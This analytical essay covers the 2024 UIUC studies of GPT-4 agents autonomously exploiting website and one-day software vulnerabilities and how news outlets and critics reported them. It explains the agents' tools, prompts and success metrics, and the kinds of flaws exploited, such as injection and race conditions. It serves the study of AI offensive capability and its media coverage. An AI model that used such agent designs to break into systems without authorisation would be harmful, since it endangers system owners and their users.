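# How the press and policymakers received the 2024 studies of language-model agents hacking systems

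## What it means for an AI agent to exploit a software flaw

In 2024 Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) published three papers on whether a language model can break into computer systems by itself. The February paper dealt with test websites, the April paper with publicly known flaws in real software, and the June paper with flaws that the researchers did not describe to the model. In the April paper's headline result, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given a written description of each, and 7% without the descriptions. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked, and they ran the tests on isolated copies of the software. Readers need some vocabulary from computer security to tell whether a news story or government assessment kept, dropped or changed these conditions.

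### From chatbot to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Someone who asks an LLM chatbot how to test a website for weaknesses gets suggestions, and must then try those suggestions on the site and paste the results back to get further advice.

An LLM agent can act on a computer without a person carrying out each step. Its developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser and a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The model writes a request, for example to open a certain page. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then writes its next request. The cycle repeats, often dozens of times. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, February 2024) names three abilities that mattered for its purposes: using tools,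 planning and reacting to what the tools return, and reading documents. It calls tool use critical because without it a person would have to perform each action and report the result.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) describes an agent built with only 91 lines of code. The code joined the model to a prompt, a standard framework that runs the agent's cycle of actions, and tools including web search, a file editor and a means of running code. The prompt encouraged the agent to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. People still chose the targets, wrote the prompt and checked by hand whether the attack had worked, so "autonomous" in these papers describes the agent's work between the prompt and that check.

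### One flaw, from discovery to neglect

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its makers did not intend, and an exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. Official definitions of *vulnerability* are wider. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, also includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls.

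Suppose small public libraries run their online catalogues on a fictional free program called Lendlib. Because of a programming mistake, version 2.0 sends whatever a visitor types in the search box to the database without checking it. A visitor who enters certain text gets back borrowers' home addresses instead of book titles. The mistake is the vulnerability, and the text that brings up the addresses is an exploit.

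Nobody notices the mistake for two years. On 3 March a security researcher finds it and writes privately to Lendlib's maintainers. The researcher and the maintainers agree to keep it secret while the maintainers prepare a correction, an arrangement known as an embargo. On 14 April the maintainers release the correction, or patch, as version 2.1, which checks what visitors type. The patch protects only the libraries that install it.

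On the same day the flaw receives an entry, numbered CVE-1900-0001, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public international catalogue of known flaws. The catalogue's managers reserve numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for made-up examples. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an entry to identify an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw where known, summarise the flaw in prose and link to at least one public source. The description for Lendlib might be a single sentence stating that the search page in versions before 2.1 lets a remote visitor read the database by entering specially written search text. Anyone can read the description, including attackers, but an entry need not include a working exploit. In April, Fang and colleagues pointed out that many disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, so an attacker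 has to work out the steps. NIST has also run a database that adds details such as severity scores to CVE entries. Labels such as "high" and "critical" in news stories usually come from such scores.

On 20 May the library of one small town still runs version 2.0, because the person who set up the catalogue has left. For that library the flaw is now a one-day vulnerability: publicly disclosed, but still unpatched on the system under attack. The name misleads, since the condition can last for months or years. Some security researchers write "n-day" instead. If the library never installs the patch, the flaw becomes what CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists as a "forever day". (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities.)

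"Zero-day" refers to the early part of a flaw's history, though people disagree about when that part ends. The word usually means a flaw unknown to the software's maker and defenders, who have therefore had no days to prepare. Lendlib's flaw fits this sense until 3 March. NIST similarly defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google, 2026) instead counts a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. By that test, an attack on 1 April would make Lendlib's flaw a zero-day even though the maintainers had known of it for weeks, and without any attack before 14 April it would never be one. CERT/CC lists three definitions each for "zero-day vulnerability", "zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack", and avoids the term in its guide to disclosure.

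All nine of those definitions of "zero-day" depend on whether the maker or the public knows about the flaw, or on whether a fix exists. The June paper instead used the term for published flaws that the researchers had not described to the agent.

One-days matter because so many machines, like the town library's, remain unpatched. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on Verizon's yearly breach report, exploiting vulnerabilities has overtaken using stolen credentials as the most common way into a victim's network, for the first time in the report's 19 years. That finding covers both old and new flaws. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and also found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its wide exploitation by several groups was shrinking.

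### Finding a flaw and exploiting one

An attacker who reads CVE-1900-0001 on 20 May knows which program to look for, which page to open and what sort of mistake is there. The attacker still has to write search text that the database will run as a command, which can be hard, especially if the site requires a login or its responses reveal little. An attacker who looks at the same library's website in February has forty pages to check, no reason to suspect the search box more than the login form, and no assurance that the site has any flaw.

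The April paper tested both situations. When Fang and colleagues removed the CVE description, the agent had to find the flaw before it could exploit it, and its success rate dropped to 7%. They concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The flaws were already public, so even in this harder test the agent only had to work out what was wrong with a given system, not discover a flaw that nobody knew about.

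Ordinary usage and some technical usage don't clearly separate finding a flaw from using it. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the June paper, defines exploiting a vulnerability as detecting it and then taking the actions needed to use it. Under that definition, a headline saying that AI can exploit 87% of vulnerabilities would be wrong about the April result, because the agent had help with detection. If "exploit" means only using a flaw, the headline is right about the 15 flaws in the test, but not about vulnerabilities in general.

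The difference also changes what a government or a company should do. Installing version 2.1 quickly gives the town library a good defence against an agent that can exploit only flaws it has read about. Faster patching does not help against an agent that finds unknown flaws, because no patch exists for them yet.

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system, set up so that a test harms no real users. To test Lendlib, researchers would install version 2.0 on their own machine and fill it with invented borrowers. The software and the flaw would be real. A success there would show that the agent can make the exploit work, but not how it would fare against a library that blocks suspicious traffic or has somebody watching the logs. The need for a copy also limits which flaws researchers can test. In April, Fang and colleagues left out closed-source software, which they could not reproduce, and open-source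 flaws that they could not get to run.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. If that data included text from June, it might have contained the Lendlib entry or an account of how to use the flaw, and the model could then reproduce from that text what it seemed to work out. The version of GPT-4 in the April tests had a cutoff of 6 November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that date. For the June paper, Zhu and colleagues used only flaws made public after the model's stated cutoff.

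### Five attempts or one

An LLM agent given identical instructions may exploit a flaw on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers run each test several times. The UIUC papers report two success rates. Pass at 5 is the share of flaws that the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. The single-attempt success rate, which the papers call "overall success rate" or "pass at 1", is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

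The two can lie far apart. Take an agent that succeeds in 40% of its attempts, whatever the flaw, and suppose that the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next. Each attempt fails with a probability of 0.6. The chance that five in a row all fail is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.08. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. After two attempts the chance is 64%, and after three it is 78%. The agent is no more skilful at the fifth attempt than at the first.

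Because some flaws are harder to exploit than others, the single-attempt success rate and pass at 5, the share of flaws exploited at least once in five attempts, cannot be calculated from each other. If an agent tries each of ten flaws five times and succeeds in twenty of the fifty attempts, its single-attempt rate is 40%. Its pass at 5 is also 40% if it exploits four of the flaws every time and the other six never, but 100% if it exploits every flaw exactly twice. In the February tests, GPT-4 had a single-attempt rate of 42.7% and a pass at 5 of 73.3%. Pass at 5 would have been 94% if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, but it was lower because GPT-4 succeeded every time on two of the flaws and never on four.

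Fang and colleagues justified the five attempts in February by saying that an attack needs to succeed only once, and Zhu and colleagues call pass at 5 their primary metric for the same reason. This is a fair description of what an attacker wants, particularly when attempts are cheap, and in April an average attempt cost $3.52. But it assumes that the attacker gets five tries, and on a live system a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the staff. The attacker also needs some way to recognise which attempt worked, which the researchers did themselves in the April tests. A librarian who wants to know what will probably happen the next time an agent tries to hack the catalogue needs the single-attempt rate.

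Readers can easily mistake the first figure for the second. "A success rate of 87%" sounds like 87 successes in every 100 attempts, but the April agent had 40. The papers' wording encourages this mistake. In April, Fang and colleagues wrote of an "87% success rate" in the running text and gave the 40% only in a table and a cost calculation. In February, Fang and colleagues used "overall success rate" for pass at 5 in the text and for the single-attempt rate in the table beside it. A reporter could therefore quote either paper accurately and still mislead readers. The percentages also suggest more precision than a test of 15 flaws can support. A result of 87% represents 13 flaws and 7% represents one, so one flaw more or less changes the result by almost seven points.

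### Preprints, and what people believed in early 2024

All three papers first appeared as preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before other specialists review them for a journal or conference. The June paper did not appear in conference proceedings until March 2026. Reporters may find a preprint on the server, on social media or through a university's press office. Officials may find it later, in a news story, an expert's testimony or the references of another report. Researchers can revise a preprint after posting it, but articles about the first version stay as they were.

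When the February paper appeared, most research on language models and hacking concerned chatbots that helped a human hacker, which Fang and colleagues call "human uplift". Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, for example, had studied language models as aids in penetration testing, in which a system's owner hires people to attack it and report what they find. Others had shown that a chatbot would write simple malicious software if a user asked in the right way. Work on attacks without a human operator was mainly speculative, such as Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson's 2022 work on whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. Fang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no systematic study of agents that carry out attacks by themselves.

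This picture of the field comes from researchers with an interest in the novelty of their own work, and they were not the only ones testing such agents. In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues published tests of their own agents on security tasks. Fang and colleagues wrote in April that those agents did substantially worse than GPT-4 had in their own tests at Illinois. They guessed that the prompt was the main reason, but they could not check because the details of the other agents were not public.

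## The website and one-day studies and their first news coverage, February to May 2024

In the February study, GPT-4 had to break into websites without any hint about their flaws, whereas in the April study it had the public description of each flaw. Reporters sometimes confused the two studies, and one reported the April results under the February paper's title.

### Practice websites, and fifty live ones

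For the February study, Fang and colleagues built websites with a working database and server behind them and ran them in a sandbox. The sites contained 15 flaws. The researchers rated four as easy, six as medium and five as hard. One easy flaw was much like Lendlib's, in that the website passed typed text straight to its database. In one hard case, the website returned no error messages, so the agent had to work out the structure of the database with almost no feedback. The researchers set a goal for each flaw, such as stealing private user information, and gave the agent five attempts of up to ten minutes each to reach it.

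Fang and colleagues gave the agent a browser, a terminal, a means of running code, a detailed prompt and six documents on web attacks that they had collected from the public internet. The documents were general guides, without instructions for the test sites. When the researchers removed either the documents or the detailed prompt, the agent exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones.

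With its full setup, the GPT-4 agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, a pass at 5 of 73.3%. These were all four easy flaws, five of the medium ones and two of the hard ones. Its single-attempt success rate was 42.7%, or 32 successes in 75 attempts, so with one attempt at each flaw it would have exploited between six and seven on average. Three of the 11 flaws, including both hard ones, were each exploited only once in five attempts. The agent exploited two of the easy flaws every time, and the researchers suspected that these had appeared very often in GPT-4's training data because teachers commonly use them as examples.

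GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exploited one flaw, and eight open-source models exploited none. One of the eight, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack in about a quarter of its attempts but could not use the websites' responses.

Fang and colleagues also tested the agent on about 50 live websites that were likely to have flaws. They discarded sites with fixed pages or secure templates and preferred old ones that nobody seemed to maintain. The agent found a flaw on one site, of a common type that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. The site recorded no personal information, and the researchers found no concrete harm. They tried to warn the site's creator but could not find contact details.

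GPT-4 found one flaw across 50 sites picked for their likely weakness, which is thin evidence about websites in general. In the abstract, the researchers claimed that GPT-4 can find vulnerabilities "in websites in the wild" but gave no number. In the discussion they went further and called their results "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models", which is hard to reconcile with their own account of the live site. The statement that the tests ran on isolated copies is true of those behind the 73.3% figure, but not of this part of the study.

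### Published flaws in real software

By April, Fang and colleagues were describing their own earlier targets as "toy websites". For their new study, they wanted flaws in software that people actually use. They collected 14 from the CVE list, including flaws in WordPress plugins, Python packages and a program for running software in containers. They added one from a 2017 academic paper by Todd Warszawski and Peter Bailis. This flaw, called ACIDRain, occurs when a website mishandles database requests that arrive at almost the same moment. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange, and the researchers imitated it on WooCommerce, a platform for online shops.

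Fang and colleagues could include only flaws they could reproduce, and they mention vague CVE descriptions as one reason they could not reproduce some. The remaining flaws were therefore more likely to have clear descriptions, which suits an agent that works from descriptions. Eight of the 15 were rated "high" or "critical" in severity. Only two were critical, and GPT-4 failed on one of those. New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* later misreported the result as 87% of "critical-severity CVEs", when 87% was the success rate across all 15 flaws.

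With five attempts at each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, and 30 of its 75 attempts succeeded. One failure was in Iris, a web program for teams that respond to security incidents, whose menus the agent could not navigate. The other was in Hertzbeat, a monitoring tool. That flaw's detailed description is in Chinese, which the researchers thought might have confused an agent with an English prompt. Both flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so the agent exploited all four of the older flaws and nine of the 11 newer ones (82%). This is some evidence that it was not just repeating its training data. The researchers published a success rate for each flaw in February but not in April, so readers cannot tell how many of the 13 flaws the agent exploited only once in five attempts.

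The agent could search the web for explanations of a flaw, or even for someone else's working exploit, and the paper contains no record of what it searched for or found. The security researcher Chris Rohlf raised this point in his criticism of the study. Even if a flaw was disclosed after the model's training cutoff, the model could still have read about it on the web.

Without the descriptions GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, but finding the flaw was not its only difficulty. In this harder test the agent identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, which is five of the 15, and then exploited only one of the five. Evidently the description did more than point to the right place: it also helped with the exploit itself. The researchers noticed that without it the agent tended to choose one kind of attack and stay with it, trying variations instead of going back to consider other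 kinds. They thought that a planning step, or several agents working together, might help. (They also report that the agent found 55.6% of the flaws published after the cutoff. There were 11 of these, and no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine does.)

Nine other models, the same as in February, exploited none of the 15 flaws. ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source programs that professional testers use to look for flaws, also scored 0%, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers could not run the two programs on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they point out that such scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously.

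Both papers also compare the agent's cost with a human's. In February, the researchers put the agent at $9.81 per website and a human at about $80, after trying several of the attacks themselves. In April, they put the agent at $8.80 per exploit, counting failed attempts, and a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. They called the human figures estimates, and neither study timed experts against the agent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for part of both studies.

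### How much fifteen flaws can bear

Suppose that the researchers had drawn their 15 flaws at random from a large pool of one-day vulnerabilities. The agent's success rate in the whole pool could still be some way from its rate in the sample. A Wilson interval, which is a standard method for small samples, gives a range of rates for the pool that are reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the observed share, n the number of flaws and z = 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%, the ends of the range are

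( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 62% to 96% for 13 of 15 flaws, 1% to 30% for one of 15, and 48% to 89% for the 11 of 15 in February.

The two April ranges do not overlap, and both figures come from the same 15 flaws, so the small sample does not explain the fall from 87% to 7%. The exact figures are imprecise, however. An agent that could exploit two thirds of all one-day vulnerabilities might well have scored 87%, and one that could find and exploit a quarter of them without help might have scored 7%.

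These ranges also make the study look stronger than it is, because the sample was not random. The researchers chose open-source flaws they could reproduce and added ACIDRain, they said, for its complexity and severity. Five of the 15 flaws are of the same type as the flaw on the live website. Two of those five share a CVE number, a publication date and a severity score, so they may not be separate cases. Such a sample cannot support an estimate for the many thousands of entries in the CVE list, or for commercial software, which the researchers left out.

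### The website study in the news

The titles of both papers state that LLM agents "can autonomously" hack or exploit something. In the February abstract, Fang and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 can hack websites without knowing the flaw beforehand, but they gave no figures, not even the number of flaws or the success rate, and did not mention that nearly all the work took place in a sandbox. In the April abstract, they gave the number of flaws and introduced the 7% figure with the word "Fortunately".

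On 23 February the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) reprinted that abstract on his widely read blog, in *AIs Hacking Websites*. New Scientist's headline that month also gave little context: "GPT-4 developer tool can hack websites without human help". Invicti, which sells tools for testing websites, was more careful. Its *Will autonomous hacking bots change cybersecurity forever* described a sandboxed test environment with 15 flaws of varying difficulty, and advised readers to look closely at what the research showed.

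The university published its own account on 2 May. In *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, Adams (2024) wrote that the researchers had confined their tests to secure sandboxed websites, and mentioned the six documents. He also quoted a passage from the February paper that contains the 73.3% figure, but the quotation omits the accompanying bracket, "(11 out of 15, pass at 5)", without marking the omission. Readers of the article therefore saw the percentage without the number of flaws or the five attempts.

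Adams made other slips. He wrote that the tool could hack websites "without prompting", but the researchers had found that their detailed prompt was important to its success. He described GPT-4 as open source, which it is not, and he reported that the tests had shown agents hacking faster and more cheaply than humans. He gave no results from the April study himself and instead quoted other outlets' coverage of it.

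The university press office's article came out after many of the April reports, so it does not explain the exaggerations in that month's coverage. Kang told Adams that the attention was "partially due to luck", because people with many followers on Twitter had come across his work and shared it.

### The headlines in April

Some headlines kept the most important condition, that GPT-4 was given descriptions of the vulnerabilities. The Register, a technology news site, reported that GPT-4 can exploit real vulnerabilities "by reading security advisories", and Slashdot's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Real Vulnerabilities By Reading Security Advisories* (2024) followed it closely. heise online's *l+f*, a short item from a German technology site, also mentioned the descriptions in its headline. So did Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), but "most vulns"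 goes far beyond 13 flaws. The magazine broadened the claim further in its opening sentence, writing that agents can exploit "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems today".

Other headlines presented the percentage as a fact about one-day vulnerabilities in general. These included Jackson's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*, for TechRepublic, and Gregory's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*, for IBM. Both articles were much more careful than their headlines. The same is true of Siegal's (2024) *GPT-4 can exploit security flaws on its own, study shows*, for the consumer technology site BGR. "On its own" is defensible if it means that no person directed each step, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the agent started with no information.

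A few headlines were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* has no basis in the study, since none of the 15 flaws was in a chip. The article compared the study's implications with those of Spectre and Meltdown, two famous processor flaws, which may explain the headline. Adams later quoted that comparison in the university's article without noting that the study did not involve processors. Williams's TechRadar headline, *Could ChatGPT be the next big cybersecurity worry*, continued with a claim, attributed to researchers, that ChatGPT "can crack systems faster than ever before". The researchers had measured success, steps and costs, but not speed.

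The most consequential mistake was the term "zero-day", which appeared in coverage within days of the April paper, almost two months before the group used it for its own results. In *OpenAI Used to Exploit Real-World Security Vulnerabilities*, published on the site ZeroSecurity on 17 April, Kyle (2024) wrote that agents outperformed scanners on "Zero-Day Flaws". Maruccia's TechSpot article, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, used the term in both its title and its body. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), also used the term.

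On 23 April the magazine Security Today published a similar report, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Dirks, 2024), which defined zero-days as flaws that somebody has identified but nobody has patched. The article is consistent with that definition, but few readers in the security trade would understand the headline that way. A zero-day in the usual sense has no CVE description for an agent to read, as a TechSpot reader pointed out in a comment on Maruccia's article. Maruccia had also written that no patches existed at the time of the tests, but Fang and colleagues note that CVE entries typically appear after the software's maker has released a patch.

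Two outlets reported the same results more cautiously. Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024) presented the study as one step in a gradual development. ITPro based its headline, *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, on the agent's dependence on the descriptions. Whether the coverage said "overhyped" or "all by itself" depended largely on which of the paper's two percentages a journalist put first.

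### What the articles kept

The table covers the main text of 13 reports on the April study, with the paper's abstract for comparison. Vumetric's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities, Study Finds* (2024) is a security company's summary of Jackson's article. Waters (2024) wrote *UIUC Study* for the magazine Campus Technology on 1 July, later than the other reports.

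| Text | Agent had a description | 7% without it | 15 flaws | Best of five attempts | Isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, abstract | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Axios | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dark Reading | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dirks, Security Today | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gregory, IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ITPro | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
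| Jackson, TechRepublic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maruccia, TechSpot | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Siegal, BGR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Slashdot | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only for the February study |
| Tom's Hardware | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vumetric | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Waters, Campus Technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Williams, TechRadar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

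All 13 reports mention that the agent was given descriptions of the flaws, 11 give the number of flaws, and seven give the 7% success rate without descriptions. None explains that the 87% success rate counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, or mentions that the April tests ran on isolated copies of the software. The paper's abstract omits the same two conditions.

Dark Reading, Jackson, Gregory and ITPro all used details from beyond the abstract, such as the reasons for the two failures or the number of steps. The paper's wording is therefore a more likely explanation for how journalists handled the five attempts than their having read only the abstract. In February Fang and colleagues had explained that they ran five trials and counted one success as enough. In April they wrote only "pass at 5", a term that few people outside machine learning would recognise.

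Slashdot's failure to mention the sandbox in the new study is harder to excuse, because the researchers mentioned it plainly in their account of the experiment and again in their ethics statement. But they also stressed throughout that the flaws were in "real-world systems", unlike the toy problems of earlier work. Slashdot conveyed this contrast by mentioning a sandbox only for the earlier research, so a reader could easily have supposed that the agent was now attacking systems in use.

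Leaving out the five attempts led to an error in the coverage. Gregory wrote that ChatGPT could exploit one-day vulnerabilities "87% of the time", and heise online wrote that GPT-4 succeeded "in 87 percent of cases". The agent actually succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Gregory, who otherwise reported the limits well, also described the fall from 87% to 7% as "an 80% decrease". It is a fall of 80 percentage points, or about 92%. In a follow-up that September, Gregory (2024) interviewed Shanchieh Yang, a cybersecurity researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, who questioned the 87%.

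Of the six reports that omitted the 7% figure, Slashdot's came closest to including it. Its post quotes the abstract up to the comparison with the scanners, stopping just before the sentence that gives the figure and says that the agent depends on the descriptions.

Maruccia qualified TechSpot's headline by writing that GPT-4 needs the complete CVE description, but he left out the 7% success rate without it, so his readers could not see how much the description mattered. In the comments, a second reader objected that the study had shown the opposite of "all by itself". That reader went too far in asserting that GPT-4 only looked up exploits from its training. The agent had exploited nine flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff, although it could search the web, so it is unclear how much of the work was its own.

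ITPro gave the fullest account of the harder test, reporting that GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one of those. It also reported that the researchers had no access to Anthropic's Claude 3 or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's commercial rivals at the time. The claim that only GPT-4 could exploit the flaws therefore rested on a comparison with GPT-3.5 and open-source models. Williams presented the 7% as a "caveat" directly after the success rate. Despite the problems with its headline, Tom's Hardware explained clearly that GPT-4 could attack only flaws it had been given descriptions of.

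Jackson wrote the most thorough of the news reports, covering the costs, the steps, the tools and the harder test. One of her subheadings reads that GPT-4 "cannot autonomously exploit zero-day vulnerabilities". The results don't support a claim that strong, because the agent exploited one of the 15 flaws without a description, the data are compatible with a rate as high as 30%, and none of the flaws was a zero-day in the usual sense. Jackson also took the agent's internet access more seriously than the other reporters did. She pointed out that it could have found any public information about how to exploit the flaws, and asked Kang about this. He answered that such information exists for flaws such as ACIDRain, but that using it is not trivial and takes some knowledge of computer science.

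The other common embellishment concerned human hackers. Tom's Hardware wrote that GPT-4 was exploiting vulnerabilities "consistently better and faster than human professionals", citing the researchers' estimate that it was 2.8 times cheaper. Dark Reading wrote that hackers could now automate exploits "in minutes flat". Neither study supports a claim about the agents' skill relative to professionals, and the April paper gives no times for the agent.

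### Errors that spread and errors that stopped

When one outlet drew on another's story, its accuracy depended on whether the writer went back to the paper. Siegal credited TechSpot with spotting the study, but he replaced its term "zero-day" with the researchers' "one-day" and added the 7% figure that Maruccia had left out. He had clearly read the paper, since he quoted its conclusion.

Vumetric's shortened version of Jackson's article is much less careful than the original. It omits the 7% figure and the number of flaws, and it mentions the condition about descriptions only in the last sentence. It also repeats Jackson's mistake of giving GPT-4's knowledge cutoff as 26 November 2023 instead of 6 November.

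Waters's article for Campus Technology reports the April study accurately, including the CVE descriptions, the 15 flaws and the 7%, but gives it the title of the February paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. He repeated the mistake in *Generative AI Agents Can Exploit Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, his version for another education magazine, THE Journal (Waters, 2024). Readers who looked up the February paper would have found a study of practice websites with a success rate of 73.3% and no CVE descriptions. Someone who combined the two studies might well conclude, wrongly, that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of real flaws without knowing what they were.

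### What Kang told reporters

Kang's statements to the press were mostly more modest than the headlines. He told Dark Reading that for the moment the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do", and recommended ordinary security practices. He told Jackson that the danger lay in cost, because exploiting one-day vulnerabilities had been manual work and more of it would be automatic if language models became cheap enough. He also told her that by "autonomous" he meant that GPT-4 could make a plan for exploiting a flaw. That is a much narrower claim than "all by itself", but it appeared only well into the article.

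On 26 April Axios quoted Kang complaining that many people had read the work as though the group were "making really strong statements on what AI agents are capable of today". He said the researchers wanted to show "the trends and capabilities". His complaint is fair for some of the coverage, but that reading is understandable when both papers have "can autonomously" in their titles, and two measurements a few weeks apart, on different tasks with the same model, cannot establish a trend. Kang noted that developers had released more advanced models since January, when, according to Axios, the group had run most of its tests. That date fits the February study better, since 11 of the 15 flaws in the April paper became public on 31 January or later.

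Kang was more confident about the work's importance when he spoke to Adams, the university's reporter. "We were the first to show the possibility of LLM agents" in cybersecurity, he said. He proposed that companies offer the public a limited model and keep a less restricted one for authorised developers. He had already talked to some policymakers and congressional staff about these issues, and said that NIST was thinking about them too.

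## Security researchers' objections and the authors' answers

The security researcher Chris Rohlf published the most detailed criticism of the UIUC papers. He reviewed the February paper on 19 February 2024 and the April paper on 21 April, after seeing it in the news. Both times he assumed the authors had acted in good faith, but concluded that they had claimed more than their evidence supported and had withheld what others needed to check it.

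### Existing tools and the website study

Rohlf objected in his earlier review, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), that the researchers had not compared GPT-4 with ordinary hacking software. Programs such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by brute force, sometimes after hundreds of requests. According to Rohlf, sqlmap could handle the hard case in which the website returns almost no feedback. Without a comparison, nobody could judge whether the agent gave attackers any advantage. He added that public websites often receive tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes. If so, a few failed attempts may go unnoticed, and counting the agent as successful when any of five attempts works is more realistic than it seems.

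In April, Fang and colleagues ran two existing programs, ZAP and Metasploit, though not on every flaw. They mentioned Burp only as related work.

Rohlf also complained that the February paper gave almost no details about the test websites, such as how complex they were or what language their code was in. The researchers described the agent reading source code as one step in an attack, and he inferred that they had given it the sites' code. That would be unusual help, since businesses seldom publish the code they write for their own sites. He also stressed that the agent had found only one flaw among about 50 live websites, but he overstated his case by calling it "not exploitable". The researchers had written only that they found no concrete harm.

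### An easy sample

The second review, Rohlf's *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. Rohlf wrote that the research "does not prove or demonstrate" automatic exploit generation, which leaves open whether GPT-4 was capable of it.

Rohlf first objected to the sample. The CVE list gains thousands of entries a year, and the study's 15 flaws were mostly of common types, with exploits often only a few lines long. Old software is hard to rebuild, so researchers who keep only the flaws they can reproduce will tend to keep the easy ones. Rohlf suspected that this was the main reason the study could mislead. Fang and colleagues say they kept only flaws they could reproduce, and nothing else in their paper removes the problem.

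Rohlf was less accurate about the other selection criteria. He wrote that the researchers had chosen flaws discovered after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, but four of the 15 were discovered before it. Short exploits can also require long attacks. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, the agent took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate the site.

### What the agent could look up

Rohlf's strongest objection concerned the agent's web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Each was linked from the flaw's entry in NIST's vulnerability database, and that link was often the first result on Google. He thought that the agent was "likely using" these exploits, and that the study therefore showed GPT-4 "seamlessly joining existing content and code snippets" rather than working out attacks.

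The agent could have read about the flaws during the test, so GPT-4's success on nine of the 11 published after its knowledge cutoff does not answer this objection. The 11 flaws that Rohlf identified as having public exploits may not be the same 11, but they could include all nine that GPT-4 exploited.

By Rohlf's count, GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, including at least two for which he had found no public exploit. One of these may be ACIDRain, which has no CVE entry, although an academic paper explains the attack. The agent failed on Hertzbeat even though Rohlf found a working example in the Chinese advisory, which he called "rather trivial" to extract and use. When he asked GPT-4 to explain the advisory, it did so in detail, which suggests that the test understated what the model could do with that flaw.

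The test without CVE descriptions fits Rohlf's explanation fairly well. Fang and colleagues don't mention removing web search for that test. If the agent could still search, it had no CVE entry to look up and so no direct route to the linked exploits. This might be why it exploited only one of the five flaws it identified. In his TechSpot article, Maruccia wrote that GPT-4 needed the full description "and additional information through embedded links", but he gave no source for the claim about links and the paper doesn't mention it. A CVE description also contains technical details that help with an attack, however, so the fall from 87% to 7% is compatible with either explanation.

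Rohlf ran a small experiment in which he gave GPT-4 only a CVE description. It failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supply. He tested only one flaw, and did not report how many attempts he made or whether GPT-4 could try things out in a terminal. Repeating the April test with descriptions but without web search would have answered his objection, but the April paper does not include that experiment.

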